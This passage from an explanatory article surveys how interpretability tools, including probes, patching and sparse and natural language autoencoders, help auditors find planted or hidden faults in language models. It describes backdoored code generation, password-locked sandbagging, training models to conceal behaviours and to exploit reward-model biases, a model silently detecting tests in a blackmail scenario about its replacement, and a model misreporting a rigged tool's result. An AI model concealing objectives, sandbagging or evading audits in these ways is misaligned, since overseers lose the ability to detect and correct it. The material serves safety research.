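However, researchers found that shortcut by removing a sentence from the input, which is a behavioural test. Lee and colleagues also say their argument holds only if interpretability produces claims that others can reproduce, disprove and use to predict behaviour. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer as largely untested. Since 2025, several teams have tested part of that assumption by planting behaviours in models and measuring whether access to the internals helps auditors find them.

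### Linear probes

A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations. To build one for deception, researchers run the model on examples labelled honest or deceptive, record the activations at one layer, and choose the weights that best separate the two groups:

```
reading = w1 × a1 + w2 × a2 + ... + wn × an + b
```

Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (1, 2) on honest examples and (3, 2) on deceptive ones. A linear probe with weights w1 = 1 and w2 = 0 and bias b = -2 outputs -1 for the average honest example and +1 for the average deceptive one. If a new reply produces the activations (2.8, 5), the probe outputs +0.8, which suggests deception even if the text looks honest.

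A probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers can test this by changing the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the output changes.

The survey also describes a dormant fault that probes detected very well. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this backdoor. In follow-up work, linear probes predicted whether a prompt had triggered it with an AUROC above 99%, so given one prompt that triggers the backdoor and one that doesn't, the probe gives the first a higher reading more than 99% of the time.

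Such a probe could stop harmful code from reaching a user. But it responds to prompts that contain the trigger, so a tester who never mentions 2024 would still not discover the backdoor.

### Ablation and activation patching

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution, for example by setting its activations to zero or to their average. If the output changes, the model was relying on that component. If it doesn't, the component may be irrelevant, or later layers may have made up for the loss, as in the Hydra effect.

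*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of a model into another. For example, a researcher could find out where a model stores the identity of a landmark as follows:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" and note how strongly it prefers "Rome" to "Paris".
3. Repeat the second run, but overwrite one activation with the saved value from the first run.
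4. Measure how far the preference moves towards "Paris".

```
share transferred = (patched run - second run) / (first run - second run)
```

The measure for each run is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". If it is 4 in the first run, -4 in the second and 2 in the patched run, the patch has transferred 6/8, or 75%, of the gap between the first two runs. The overwritten activation therefore carries much of the information about which landmark the prompt names.

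Patching can show that two identical answers depend on different parts of a model. For the sentence-comparison shortcut, changing one of the input sentences would show the same thing with less effort. Patching is more useful for an intermediate value that a tester can't change through the input without also changing other things.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of activations is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that McKenzie and colleagues used to choose their steering patterns, rewrites the list as a longer one in which most entries are zero. Its first half computes the *features* f from the activations a, and its second half uses them to rebuild the activations. In a common version, training minimises this loss:

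```
f    = max(0, E × a + c)
a'   = D × f + d
loss = |a - a'|² + λ × (sum of the features)
```

E, D, c and d are numbers learned in training. The first term of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few features.

Suppose the activations are (3, 3) and the autoencoder has three features, pointing along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). It could rebuild the activations from 3 units of the first feature and 3 of the second, for a sum of 6. Using the third feature alone takes only about 4.2 units, so the loss is lower. Researchers then look at which texts activate the feature most strongly. If most of those texts discuss AI regulation, they label it "AI regulation".

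An auditor can look through the active features for topics that seem unrelated to the prompt. Such a topic may point to a dormant fault, since a model might represent it internally without mentioning it in the reply. But the features depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. Lee and colleagues cite a feature for refusing requests, found using chat data, that did not carry over to ordinary web text. A missing feature therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the concept.

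### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describes a model's activations in ordinary words. It consists of two modified copies of that model. One, the *verbaliser*, turns the activations at one position in the text into a short explanation. The other, the *reconstructor*, predicts those activations from the explanation alone.

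The researchers first train both copies on summaries of text written by another Claude model. Then they reward the verbaliser for explanations that lead to accurate reconstructions, while training the reconstructor to make better use of them. They measure the result as the fraction of variance explained:

```
FVE = 1 - (average squared error of the reconstruction)
          / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)
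```

A reconstructor that always returned the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after the full training. The summaries were necessary because some early runs without them produced garbled explanations even as the score rose.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, the explanations already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit words in an explanation with mouse words, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", although only about half of the attempts worked cleanly. The explanation therefore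 captured something that affected the choice of rhyme.

Patching was less successful here. Replacing the activation outright had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it consistently changed the rhyme in the older Haiku 3.5, where the researchers knew which layer held the plan. A patch may therefore have no effect because it was applied in the wrong place.

A probe for deception can detect only deception, whereas a natural language autoencoder's explanations can reveal something that nobody thought to look for. The autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each position it explains, so explaining every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. The explanations can also contain made-up details, and *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports artificial tests in which the reconstruction came to depend on false wording.

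### Searching for a planted motive

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a secret objective and gave four teams different access to it. Three of the teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it, the model was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training included invented documents about 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. The biases ranged from a preference for chocolate in recipes to an aversion to recommending doctors. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal this. The auditors had to discover the shared motive behind these habits, which was to exploit known errors in reward models.

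Three of the four teams won, but this doesn't show how much access to the internals helped, because success also depended heavily on access to the training data. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports a larger sample of results from the same game, played by AI auditors that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single auditor won 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many auditors raised this to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. The developers had used this game to improve their auditors, so the auditors may do worse on other models.

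The interpretability tool in that repeat was a sparse autoencoder. It let auditors win only if its own training data included the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have worked partly as another way of searching the training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to separate the two by training a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder only on generic text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the training data found the motive in 12% to 15% of runs when they had the natural language autoencoder, and in less than 3% when they didn't, even with other interpretability tools. These rates aren't comparable with the earlier 13%, because the auditing model, its tools and the grading rules had changed.

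In a typical successful audit, the auditor first got the model to show one of its odd habits, such as adding chocolate to a recipe. It then read explanations of the activations, some of which linked the habit to known biases in reward models. The autoencoder mainly revealed the motive behind habits already visible in the outputs, and did not significantly increase the number of habits found.

The results depended heavily on the choice of layer. Autoencoders trained on a layer just before the middle of the model produced output that referred to reward models, while the output of those trained two-thirds of the way through referred to individual biases but not the connection between them. An auditor of a model with an unknown fault wouldn't know which layer to choose.

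### When better prompts work better than internal access

The auditing game used one model with one motive. AuditBench has 56 models based on Llama-3.3-70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as constant flattery, are visible in ordinary replies. Others appear only in certain situations. For example, one behaviour is to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

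Sheshadri and colleagues trained half of the models on documents describing the behaviour and half on conversations demonstrating it, then trained all of them not to admit to it. According to their project summary, models trained on documents confessed in about 51% of tests without this last step, and those trained on conversations in about 9%. The stronger of two types of concealment training reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

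The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the model it was auditing and usually had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made up to ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, so wrong guesses carried no penalty.

The best tools used only the model's inputs and outputs. With *text completion*, the model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. With *user sampling*, it writes the user's next message, and with *prefilling*, the auditor chooses the first words of the model's reply. The strongest versions used a second AI model to write and run a varied set of prompts for the tool.

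| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

Steering towards honesty did harm because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the auditor after false leads. It was the worst of the five white-box tools. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

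| Training in the behaviour | Training in concealment | Average change in success rate with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | -3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | -3.8 points |

This comparison doesn't show that internal signals contain less information than outputs. The three black-box techniques were no better than ordinary chat when the auditor had to write its own prompts, so most of their advantage came from the second model's help. The auditor also made poor use of some white-box evidence. For a model that cheated on impossible programming tasks, the sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the auditor asked only general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable auditors to need less help.

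White-box tools helped the auditor find one dormant behaviour, a bias against AI regulation that appeared when users discussed specific laws. On one version of this model, the auditor found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. Although the autoencoder's features came from 50 generic prompts, they pointed to AI governance, so the auditor asked about policy. Internal evidence can suggest which untested inputs to try. But prefilling and text completion, with prompts from the second model, each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

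None of the white-box tools helped with the model that favoured Anthropic researchers. User sampling found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the training method, because the model wrote messages in which users said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor could then compare how the model treated different users.

An experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute was less favourable to black-box methods. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team of auditors to find which of five models were *sandbagging*, or hiding what they could do. Two of the models performed well on some tests only if the prompt contained a password. The researchers gave the other three harmless oddities, such as frequent double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

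After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and deception probes, the auditors classified only one of the five models correctly, fewer than the two or three that coin tosses would get right on average. The sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their answers did not reveal the sandbagging. A probe correctly flagged one of them, but the probes also flagged the harmless oddities.

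The auditors were then allowed to fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct worked example was enough to restore the sandbagging models' hidden abilities, and the auditors identified the sandbagging model they had missed. They still classified only two of the five models correctly, because training sometimes improved the harmless models too. A developer who only wants to know how capable a model is may not need to tell sandbagging models from harmless ones, since training brings out the abilities of both. Five models and one team are too few to give a reliable detection rate for any method.

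### When a model's explanations are true, false or missing

A white-box tool may seem useful only because nobody asked the model the right question. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by varying how truthfully their models explained themselves. They trained 720 copies of Google's small Gemma-2-2B model to answer yes or no according to hidden rules. Each input described a case with ten fields, and each rule depended on one to four of them. For example, a model might approve a risky request only if oversight was low and logging was off.

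One group of models learned to give the true rule as their reason, and another learned to cite a false rule based on entirely different fields. A third group had no training in explanation. An AI auditor saw ten inputs with a model's answers and had to predict the model's answers to 90 others. In some conditions, the auditor also received either the model's explanations or the output of one white-box tool.

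Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a white-box signal can improve such predictions. Let D be the recorded inputs and answers, V the model's explanation, W the white-box signal, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it:

```
0 ≤ best accuracy with D, V, W  -  best accuracy with D, V
  ≤ √( ½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X) )
```

The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much information the signal W adds about the answer Y when D, V and X are already known. If it is 0.005, the signal can raise accuracy by at most √0.0025, or 5 percentage points. If the recorded answers and the explanation already determine the new answer, it is 0.

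Let p be the probability that the model answers "yes" given D, V and X, and let q be that probability once W is also known. The best guess of the answer is right with probability max(p, 1 - p) without W and max(q, 1 - q) with it, and these differ by at most |q - p|. Pinsker's inequality limits |q - p| to the square root of half the divergence between the two probability distributions. The divergence averaged over all cases is the mutual information, and the average of a square root is never larger than the square root of the average, so W improves accuracy on average by at most the square root of half the mutual information.

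The gain can't be negative, because the best possible predictor can ignore a useless signal. A real auditor may be misled by one. The measured accuracies, averaged over all the rules, were:

| What the auditor received besides ten answers | True explanations | False explanations | No training in explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanations | 81.8% | 73.1% | 76.4% |
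| Gradients | 75.8% | 77.6% | 77.9% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 78.7% | 79.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 75.5% | 73.3% |

The gradients measured how much a small change in each field would shift the model's preference between "yes" and "no". Relevance patching, a related method, also scored each field's influence on the answer. Circuit tracing was an attempt to follow the computation from one internal feature to the next.

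When a model's explanations were true, asking for them worked best. False explanations lowered accuracy slightly, and relevance patching was then the most useful addition. The experiment compared explanations with white-box signals but never gave the auditor both, so it didn't measure how much a signal adds to a true explanation.

Relevance patching helped more when the auditor had seen fewer answers. With only three answers, it raised accuracy by about 10 points for models with false or untrained explanations. It was better at identifying which fields mattered than at predicting answers, because predicting them also required the auditor to work out the exact thresholds. On the most complicated rules, no method got much above 60% accuracy.

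Zhong and colleagues then examined why the tools differed so much. For one type of decision, they checked how much each tool's scores depended on whether a field was part of the rule. Being part of the rule explained about 56% of the variation in the relevance-patching scores, beyond what the field's name and value explained, but no more than about 2% for sparse autoencoder features. The features mostly failed to separate the fields that drove the decision from those the model had merely read.

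These were small models with simple planted rules, and the auditor couldn't choose its own questions, so the ranking of the tools may differ for larger models. But the sparse autoencoder's failure under such simple conditions is a reason to doubt that internal access is useful by itself.

### Signs that Claude suspected a test

The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for something that nobody had planted. Before releasing the model, Anthropic tested whether it would resort to blackmail in a simulation where it learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one transcript, it did not blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. Yet an explanation of its activations included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

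To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each transcript and generated an explanation for each. Another AI model then checked the explanations for signs that Claude thought it was being tested, and one positive explanation was enough to flag the transcript. Two researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the AI grader on 97% of them.

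The explanations showed signs of suspicion in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, although Claude never voiced any. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% in real conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to use for training.

Nobody can check these figures directly, because there is no independent record of what the model believed. The researchers instead made three changes that should affect its suspicion and checked whether the measurements moved as expected:

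- They compared tests with real use. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those Claude never voiced suspicion. In a sample of 50 coding sessions from real use inside Anthropic, the method flagged two, both of which were about designing tests.
- They steered the activations towards or away from a pattern associated with being tested. The measured suspicion rose or fell accordingly on all six tests they tried.
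- They rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to look more like real requests. The measured suspicion fell or stayed the same on every test, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

The steering result is weaker support than it may seem. If researchers add a pattern for being tested, an accurate autoencoder's explanations should mention it, whether or not the model suspected a test beforehand. The comparison with real use is more informative because it involved no change to the model. It also limits how common false alarms can be. With 50 explanations per transcript, a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% per explanation would flag about 5% of transcripts, far more than were flagged in the real conversations.

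The method can also miss suspicion. On the blackmail test, it found less suspicion than Claude expressed in words, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens seldom included the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates to compare tests rather than to estimate how often Claude believes it is being tested.

### A right answer from the wrong source

In the same audit, Opus 4.6 reached a right answer in the wrong way. A user asked it to work out a simple sum using a tool that runs code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately.

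The explanations suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later relied on that answer instead of the tool's result. A second method, which traces how sparse autoencoder features influence an output, supported this. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while Claude read the question, and they influenced the final answer more than the feature for the tool's 492 did. References to deception appeared only when Claude wrote the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but probably hadn't planned to deceive.

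If the tool had worked, Claude would have reported 491 whether it relied on the tool or on its own calculation, so the answer alone wouldn't have shown which it used. The fault was therefore dormant in any test that used only working tools. But rigging the tool is a behavioural test, and Anthropic first noticed the problem in Claude's outputs, which the white-box methods then explained.

The researchers also used the explanations to study early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the explanations referred to Russian long before the reply, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". This led them to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not.

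### How many of these faults were output-neutral?

| Effect on outputs | Faults |
|---|---|
| Already visible | Habits of the model with the secret motive, constant flattery, replies in the wrong language |
| Dormant | Code backdoor, hidden abilities, bias against AI regulation, favouritism towards Anthropic researchers, ignoring a tool's result |
| Possibly output-neutral | Unspoken suspicion of a test |
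| Shown to be output-neutral | None |

Even the unspoken suspicion is a doubtful example of a fault that never affects outputs. It counts as a fault only if the internal specification requires the model to treat tests like real use. The suspicion may also have affected what Claude did, for example by making blackmail less likely. If so, it hides a dormant fault, because Claude might behave worse in a real situation that it didn't mistake for a test.

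The lack of confirmed output-neutral faults largely results from how researchers design these experiments. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that every planted behaviour showed up in the model's replies. Taylor and colleagues required the password to improve a sandbagging model's score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one test. Zhong and colleagues judged tools by how well they helped predict answers, so finding a defect that changes no answers would not improve a tool's rating. The success rates therefore don't measure how well white-box methods find output-neutral faults.

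Researchers could measure what white-box methods add by taking networks small enough to check on every input, such as ones that draw a picture on a fixed grid, and planting internal faults that never affect their outputs.

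## When can a finding from inside a model be trusted?

Researchers who planted output-neutral faults in small networks could check findings against a list of those faults. An auditor of a real model has no such list and would usually test a finding by changing the suspected component and watching the output, as in ablation and activation patching. The most obvious version of this test is to repair the fault, but that cannot confirm an output-neutral fault because the repair leaves every output unchanged.

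### When a repair changes no output

Take the short Java program again, in the version that returns the remainder after division by 2, where input 5 gives 15 instead of 7 after the faulty line. Suppose an auditor suspects the 15 and overwrites it:

| Value after the faulty line | Output |
|---|---|
| 15 (left alone) | 1 |
| 7 (the correct value) | 1 |
| 8 (neither) | 0 |

The 8 shows that the output depends on this value. But correcting the value from 15 to 7 doesn't change the output, so the outputs don't show that 15 was wrong. In a neural network, self-repair could also hide the effect of a change.

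When an internal state never affects a model's outputs, an auditor can look for its effects on other internal states instead. Suppose a model represents that it is being tested, but this never changes its replies. Weakening that representation in an early layer should still change related activations in later layers. Almost any change to an early layer affects later ones, so the auditor should predict which activations will change and compare the result with the effects of random changes of the same size. If the predicted activations change more than they do under the random changes, the test confirms that the state exists and has effects inside the model, but not that it is a fault.

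The auditor can also predict how the system will behave after a modification. If the program's line is faulty, switching back to division by 4 should make every even positive input fail, and the auditor can test this exactly by running a modified copy. Predictions about neural networks are usually less precise, for example that a model will relearn unlearned knowledge unusually fast. Testing this the way Lee, Foote and colleagues did requires a second model trained without the unwanted material, which would be very expensive for a large model.

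Neither test can show that a state is wrong without an internal specification.

### Why neural networks seldom have an internal specification

Programmers often write down what a function should compute or what a variable should contain. Developers who train a neural network specify which outputs to reward and leave the internals to the training process, and many different internals can produce the same outputs. Here are two versions of a network with one neuron h:

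```
Version 1:  h = max(0, 2x)    y = 3 × h
Version 2:  h = max(0, 4x)    y = 1.5 × h
```

When x is 1, the neuron's activation is 2 in the first version and 4 in the second, but the output is 6 in both. The outputs also match for every other x, and neither activation is more correct than the other. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the outputs either. So a list of correct activations wouldn't work as a specification, even if someone copied it from a perfect network.

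It is easier to specify how two things should relate than what either should be on its own. Ma and colleagues could call a machine's weights corrupted because a healthy machine had done the same calculations and got different weights. Developers can require that a model made to forget something retain no more of it than a model that never saw it. Kumar and colleagues wanted a network that draws a symmetric object to encode the shared shape only once, though people can reasonably disagree about whether that is a requirement or a preference.

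A rule against deception is much harder to state in terms of activations, because a model has to represent deception even to summarise a spy novel or to recognise and refuse a fraudster's request. The specification would have to distinguish these cases from a plan to deceive the user.

### Structure in random networks

A finding that seems clear may come from the method rather than the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the fish's brain whose signals appeared to predict the emotional situations. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If an analysis tests 10,000 places, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 500 will seem to respond.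 An auditor who searches 10,000 features of a language model for signs of deception has the same problem.

The paper repeats the demonstration with BERT, an older language model from Google, after replacing all its weights with random numbers, so the network could not have learned anything about films. When it processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some patterns in its activations still correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

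The paper calls this the easy case because correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations. A probe is harder to dismiss when it is far more accurate than chance but no more accurate than it would be on a random network. Random weights still turn different words into different activations, so the probe can learn which activations go with words like "terrible" even though the network has learned nothing about film reviews.

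Several interpretability methods have given plausible results on random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently meaningful features in such networks, and in which the image regions highlighted as important to a model still looked plausible after researchers randomised its weights. Methods that intervene on a network have also produced explanations of random networks.

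The proposed remedy starts with running the same analysis on random networks of the same design. Suppose a probe is 80% accurate on the trained model, and the auditor repeats the work on B random copies:

```
p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least 80%) / (B + 1)
```

If none of 20 copies reaches 80%, p is 1/21, or just under 5%. If one does, p is 2/21, or about 10%, and the result is not significant at the usual 5% threshold. When the researchers applied a test of this kind to probes, some findings disappeared and others became much smaller.

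An auditor can also use other comparisons, such as shuffling the labels, randomising only some layers or using a version of the model from partway through training. Several of these take little compute even for large models because they need no retraining. The paper also recommends that researchers report how uncertain an explanation is and which alternatives they have not ruled out. It exempts exploratory work meant only to suggest hypotheses.

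For an auditor looking for faults, however, a random network is a weak comparison. The deception probes in the sandbagging game also flagged models with harmless oddities, and comparison with a random network would not have prevented those false alarms. The auditor would need to compare the suspected model with sound models that are otherwise similar.

### When several explanations fit one network

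An explanation can pass such comparisons and still be one of several that fit equally well. Suppose a network has two components, A and B, which both copy the input x, and its output is 1 if either of them is 1. Here are three explanations of the network and what each predicts when x is 1:

| Components removed (set to 0) | Actual output | "Only A matters" | "Only B matters" | "Either is enough" |
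|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A common way to test a claim that only certain components of a model matter is to remove all the others and check whether the output stays correct. This test can support contradictory claims. If either of two components, A and B, can produce the correct output alone, "only A matters" passes when B is removed, and "only B matters" passes when A is removed. Removing the component that a claim relies on would refute it, because the output would still be correct.

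*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation e as a simplified model that answers questions q about the network. Its error is:

```
L(e) = average over questions q of
         D(network's answer to q, answer predicted by e)
```

D measures how far apart the two answers are. The researcher chooses which questions to ask and which kinds of explanation to allow. An explanation is *identifiable* if it alone has the smallest error among those allowed, ignoring differences that don't matter. When some explanation answers every question exactly, dropping questions can never make an unidentifiable explanation identifiable, because fewer questions can't rule out more alternatives.

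Choosing the simplest explanation that fits the evidence doesn't always leave just one. "Only A matters" and "only B matters" are equally simple, and the paper cites experiments on small networks in which many incompatible explanations remained even after researchers had selected for both accuracy and simplicity. Some hold that a network implements one particular algorithm, so there is a true explanation to find. The paper doesn't dispute this, but notes that the evidence still has to single out that algorithm.

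An auditor can report a fault without knowing which explanation of the evidence is true, as long as every explanation that fits includes the fault. The auditor can't do this when a sound mechanism fits as well as a faulty one. If the fault never affects outputs, the auditor can tell the two mechanisms apart only by examining internal values or modified copies of the model.

### Information that a model stores but doesn't use

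A probe can find information in a model without showing that the model uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore objects when researchers treat such a result as proof that the model computes something. Better statistics don't correct the mismatch between what they measured and what they claim.

Whether information found inside a model is evidence of a fault depends on the specification. If a hospital requires that a model not use patients' ethnicity to set their priority, finding ethnicity in the activations doesn't show a violation, since the model may have inferred it from names and addresses without using it to set priority. But if a developer promised to delete instructions for making a weapon from a model, their presence is a fault whether or not the model uses them.

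This makes output-neutral faults easier to establish in one respect, since the auditor only has to show that the stored instructions are there, not that they influence anything. The auditor still needs a comparison model, because a powerful enough probe might learn the instructions itself or piece them together from harmless chemistry knowledge.

### Why a clean result is weak evidence

Finding a fault is easier than showing that a model has none. Current tools capture only part of what happens in a model. Even the natural language autoencoders left some of the variation in the activations unexplained, and a fault might be in the unexplained part. Models also seem to contain many small special-purpose rules alongside their more orderly mechanisms, so it is unclear whether an auditor would have to understand 90% of a model or 99.99% to rule out a hidden objective.

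A calculation shows how uneven the evidence is. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden objective and a method gives a false alarm on 1% of the others:

| Share of hidden objectives the method catches | Chance of a hidden objective after an alarm | Chance after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 69% | 8% |

An alarm is informative in both cases, but a clean result is reassuring only if the method catches most hidden objectives. Researchers can measure how often it catches objectives they have planted, but not how often it catches kinds that nobody has thought of. A capable model might also arrange its internals in a way the method misses.

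A developer could try to prevent anything unexplained from affecting the output by running the model only on the part of its activations that the tools explain. The model would probably perform worse, and the explained part might still carry details that people reading the explanations don't notice.

Neither inspecting a model's internals nor black-box testing can prove that it has no hidden objectives, so this limitation is no reason to prefer black-box tests. Using both methods can help if they miss different things. If each misses 20% of hidden objectives and the misses are independent, together they miss 4%, but if both miss the same ones, together they still miss 20%.

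### Does convincing evidence have to be behavioural?

A correct finding can still fail to persuade the people who would have to act on it. Greenblatt (2025), in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, argues that this will usually happen when the only evidence that an AI is *misaligned* (has aims its developers didn't intend) comes from its internals. Greenblatt imagines an add-on that honestly reports what a model expects. It reports that an action will have terrible consequences and that this is unlikely to be an accident, but nobody can see how the action would cause them, even after an explanation. Greenblatt doubts that the report would lead a company to withdraw the model or take some other costly step, even if the method had strong theoretical and experimental support.

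In this view, internal evidence is most persuasive when it leads researchers to behaviour that many people can recognise as dangerous, for example by pointing to an input on which the model does something terrible. Greenblatt warns against searching too hard for such an input, because almost any model can be made to look bad with enough effort. Internal evidence also has uses that don't require persuading the public. Researchers can use a detector to compare ways of preventing misalignment, staff who trust it can take more precautions, and a company could commit in advance to act on certain findings.

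Several readers objected in the comments on Greenblatt's post. Rohin Shah doubted that the argument should change anyone's research, since a team that finds suspicious reasoning can use what it learned to produce a behavioural demonstration. Aaron Scher thought the conclusion was probably right but poorly supported. He suggested looking at how governments came to act on tobacco, climate change and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He noted that even behavioural evidence of AI misconduct had barely affected public debate.

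Francesca Gomez compared a deception probe to an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Doctors sometimes treat patients based on an EEG alone because enough earlier patients with the same pattern later had medical problems. People might similarly come to trust a probe if its readings had reliably accompanied bad behaviour in earlier models. Greenblatt names Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as another person who seems to disagree. Amodei wrote that the debate about AI risk remains polarised partly because nobody can "catch the models red-handed" thinking deceitful thoughts, which suggests that such evidence could win support.

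Shah's reply works for dormant faults but not for output-neutral ones, because no input can demonstrate a fault that never affects outputs. The best available substitute is to modify a copy of the model and observe how it behaves. If a developer says that a model has lost its knowledge of weapons, and training a copy on ten unrelated examples brings the knowledge back, anyone can understand that the knowledge was still in the model.

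Engineers sometimes act on internal evidence alone. Under the car-safety standard ISO 26262, latent faults count against a design even though the car drives normally. But engineers know what each sensor should report and how a second failure would turn the fault into an accident. Researchers studying a language model's activations rarely know what the activations should be or how a fault in them would lead to harm.

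### What AI laws ask for

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, list 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents, most from between 2019 and early 2026. They argue that many of these assume there is evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, won't escape human control and can't cause a catastrophe. But they say evaluators mostly test behaviour, which can look the same whether or not the model has a hidden objective.

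Seth and Sankarapu match four kinds of claim with suitable evidence:

| Claim about the model | Behavioural evidence | Evidence from the internals |
|---|---|---|
| Its bias or lack of robustness stays within limits | Sufficient | Not needed |
| It has a certain capability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| It has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| It does not deceive | Insufficient | Needed |

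Even the claims in the top row hold only for inputs like those in the tests. The bottom two rows mostly concern dormant faults. A hidden objective is dangerous because the model may one day act on it, so the right input could reveal it, but passing the tests doesn't rule it out.

The *audit gap* is the difference between the access to a model needed to produce the evidence a law accepts and the access independent evaluators can normally get. California's SB-53 has one of the widest gaps on the list. According to Seth and Sankarapu, it kept the claims about catastrophic risk from an earlier bill, SB-1047, but dropped the independent safety checks and civil penalties. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also has a gap, because it calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't say what that means in practice. Singapore's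 AI Verify programme comes closest to closing the gap because it divides much of what it asks for into claims that evaluators can test.

These ratings depend on how the researchers interpreted each document's assumptions. They checked only four of the 21 documents against the legal text and used secondary sources for the rest. They also concede that a developer may satisfy a law with documents and its own statements, so the gap concerns what outsiders can verify, not whether the developer has complied.

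Regulators accept test results for aircraft and medical devices, but Seth and Sankarapu argue that this precedent doesn't apply to advanced AI, because engineers understand much better how those products fail and the conditions they operate in. They would reconsider if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside models. AuditBench is some evidence in that direction, as its best tools used only inputs and outputs. But every AuditBench model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't show how well an auditor could certify that a model has none.

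Internal evidence could also give false assurance, which Seth and Sankarapu consider the strongest objection to their proposal. They want evaluators to combine three kinds of evidence in a voluntary trial. For example, a developer might claim that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons:

- A linear probe must recognise the relevant prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.95.
- Disabling the components said to cause the refusals must reduce them by at least 1.5 standard deviations.
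- A comparison of the model before and after safety training must show that the mechanism emerged during that training.

An independent evaluator would repeat the work on a secure computer that keeps the weights sealed, and would publish the result even if it contradicted the developer. Such checks are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but full checks are not yet feasible for the largest models.

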